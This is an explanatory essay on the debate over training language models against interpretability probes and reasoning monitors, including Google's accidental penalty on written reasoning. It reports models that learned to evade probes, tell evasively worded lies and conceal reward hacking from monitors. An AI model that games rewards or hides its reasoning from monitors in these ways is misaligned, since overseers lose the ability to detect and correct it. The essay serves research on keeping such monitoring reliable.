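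The same commenter proposed letting the gradient flow through the fitting of the probe as well as its score. The update would then account for how the probe will change in response, so a uniform shift would bring no benefit. This would remove one easy form of evasion, but the commenter acknowledged that the model could still use non-linear encodings.

### What counts as a held-out test

The main objection to Nanda's comparison with training on behaviour is that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and activations, but training on the activations leaves nothing further to check. If bad behaviour then disappears, the activations may simply have become misleading.

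Nanda answered that there are many different ways to test a model's internals. If linear probes fail, non-linear ones might still work, and so might activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept may also fail without probes for other concepts failing. He conceded that all of these methods might be fragile.

His answer depends on whether these tools fail independently, and there is some evidence both ways. In the November coding study, training against one text judge also weakened three others, but training against a probe did not weaken similar probes at more distant layers.

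*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, the July 2026 review, bases its rule on whether measures of alignment are independent. It credits the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo with the best statement of what developers should avoid. In his version, they must keep some measures of alignment out of training and must not train on anything remotely similar to those measures. Two measures can be similar because they miss the same misbehaviour from the start, or because they deteriorate together when training targets one of them, even if their weaknesses differed at first. The author's research group, Aether, was still studying how similar different monitors are in these ways.

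The review's argument supports using internals in training under conditions like these:

- No gradient passes through the probe, so the penalty puts no direct pressure on the activations.
- The probe penalty and the KL penalty are both strong enough to make honest answers the better option.
- The model can find an honest way to earn a high reward.
- The developer holds back probes trained on other data and at other layers, and fits new ones after the run.

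The review also favours running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues did. It says refitting the probe during training might help but isn't essential.

Wong and colleagues showed with a deception probe that avoiding the gradient isn't enough by itself. This failure is compatible with the review's position because they used a weak KL penalty and hard problems, but a developer can't easily tell in advance whether a penalty is strong enough or a task easy enough.

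### An exception modelled on the brain

Byrnes thinks Mowshowitz's argument is entirely right for ordinary language models, unless interpretability tools become good enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he describes a different design that avoids the most obvious failure. People can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering. He infers that some innate reward in the brain responds to particular activations inside a learned model of the world, much as a probe would.

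He separates beliefs from desires to explain why this doesn't immediately teach people to disguise their beliefs. Beliefs improve by predicting what happens, while rewards change only desires, which assign a value to each thought or plan. The reward therefore never directly changes the beliefs that trigger it. In a language model, the same parameters handle both beliefs and desires, so training against a probe can alter what the probe measures. One commenter suggested letting the probe update only the parameters that encode desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters.

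Byrnes later corrected his account, noting that if a system happens to deceive without triggering the alarm, the reward will still make it repeat that plan. A partly successful deception could also earn some reward and lead towards a better one. Running a probe on a frozen copy of a language model has the same strength and weakness, as the model's evasively worded lies in Cundy and Gleave's work showed.

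### Claims that need different evidence

A developer can test separately whether training has damaged one probe, whether it has damaged other probes, and whether behaviour has improved. People in this dispute often treat damage to one probe as damage to all probes, or as proof that behaviour hasn't improved.

A developer can check whether training has spoiled the probe used in it by storing undesired answers beforehand and running them through the model before and after training, with the same probe and threshold. A second training run without the penalty shows how much of any decline in detection comes from ordinary drift. This test works even if the model has stopped misbehaving. Studies that train models to evade monitors show that evasion is possible, but give little evidence of how often it happens when honest behaviour also earns a high reward.

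Showing that training has spoiled all probes would require new linear and non-linear probes to fail at every layer, even with plenty of labelled data. In the published experiments on harmful answers, new linear probes still worked. But fitting a probe requires examples of the behaviour, and a developer has none if the model has learned a kind of misbehaviour that every existing monitor misses. Old examples can show that the model still represents the old behaviour in a readable form, but not that the probe would catch the new one. This is the hardest part of Mowshowitz's argument to answer. It would justify a blind test in which one team trains a model with a hidden fault against a probe, and another team, told nothing about the fault, tries to find it with other tools.

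Improvements in behaviour should be measured with judges and tests that the trainer never used, on prompts unlike those in training. Behaviour can improve even as the probe becomes less accurate, as sometimes happened when Fel and colleagues suppressed cheating. A developer could accept losing the probe as a reliable check if other reliable checks remained.

### From research to frontier models

Some critics don't object to the research itself. One commenter objected that Goodfire, an interpretability company, seemed to plan to sell frontier developers help with training on internals. Nanda doubted this. A developer would still have to make the method work on its own systems and models, and if the fee were large, rediscovering the ideas would cost less. He didn't expect any developer to pay more than about $25 million. The commenter couldn't see how else Goodfire's investors expected it to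 make more than $1.2 billion in future profits, but was relieved that Nanda, who had talked to the company, believed it had other plans.

Goodfire openly wants to use interpretability to guide training, an aim it calls intentional design. The idea is to break a model into parts with known meanings, predict what the model would learn from each piece of data, and intervene to change what it learns. This gives the trainer more control than a single penalty on a probe's score. Its success depends on how well people understand the parts, because training can still act through those they have mislabelled or overlooked. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Goodfire announced a private beta of a training platform, Silico, in July 2026, along with a reproduction of Prasad and colleagues' method of using probes as rewards.

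Nanda also argued that frontier developers were unlikely to adopt such methods soon, because changing their training software would be too much trouble. Commenters disagreed, since adding a probe's score to the reward needs only another pass through the model. One thought it would take a few days to implement. Nanda then conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying, but he still expected refitting the probe during a run to be harder. Using the probe's score only in the reward, with no gradient passed through the probe, is therefore the easiest version to adopt.

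He also pointed out that developers have long used reward models with a linear last layer, which are much like probes on a model's final activations, and that this doesn't seem to have badly harmed interpretability. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a reward model is normally a separate network with its own activations, so the model in training can't affect its score by representing the same text differently. The precedent supports running a probe on a frozen copy more than on the model in training.

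Another commenter feared that developers would adopt any useful technique unless someone had already shown that it caused models to hide misbehaviour. The commenter cited written reasoning as a precedent, saying that Anthropic had originally trained on it and that OpenAI had to write a whole paper to argue against doing so. Nanda agreed that measuring the danger was a high priority and thought outside researchers could easily do it. But he wanted critics to show more than hidden activations. He thought they also had to show that the training had failed at its purpose or had broken an important tool.

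He thought few such tools existed. He didn't trust any lie detector, and considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published model assessments experimental. He thought internals hadn't yet proved important, except in probes for misuse. That view has become harder to defend since September, when Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reported that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it efficiently in real time. If developers come to rely on such monitors, they will have more to lose by training against them.

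### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Developers' public positions are clearer on written reasoning than on activations. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In support of this policy, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The policy doesn't settle whether Google would train on a probe.

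Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of the training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer tracking only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

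If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10 per cent. Hacking terms fell by 61 per cent, so the model may also have used fewer of them when it did mention a hack. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline.

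Penalising a model's reasoning resembles a probe penalty because both target a signal from an intermediate stage, and that signal can improve while the behaviour doesn't. But the model samples its reasoning as text, so reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of the penalised words. Training puts similar direct pressure on activations only if the gradient passes through the probe. Google's accident therefore more closely resembles gradient training against a probe than subtracting the probe's score from a reward.

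A model trained on its written reasoning can stop writing about a shortcut and work it out in its activations, where a monitor that reads only text can't detect it. Training on probes can't push the computation out of the activations in the same way, so a good enough tool for reading the whole network could still find it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* uses this to argue that training on probes is safer than training on written reasoning. It adds that people can read the reasoning directly but never could read activations, so a penalty on activations loses less of what people could already read. Although the information must be somewhere in the network, it helps a developer only if they have a tool that can find it.
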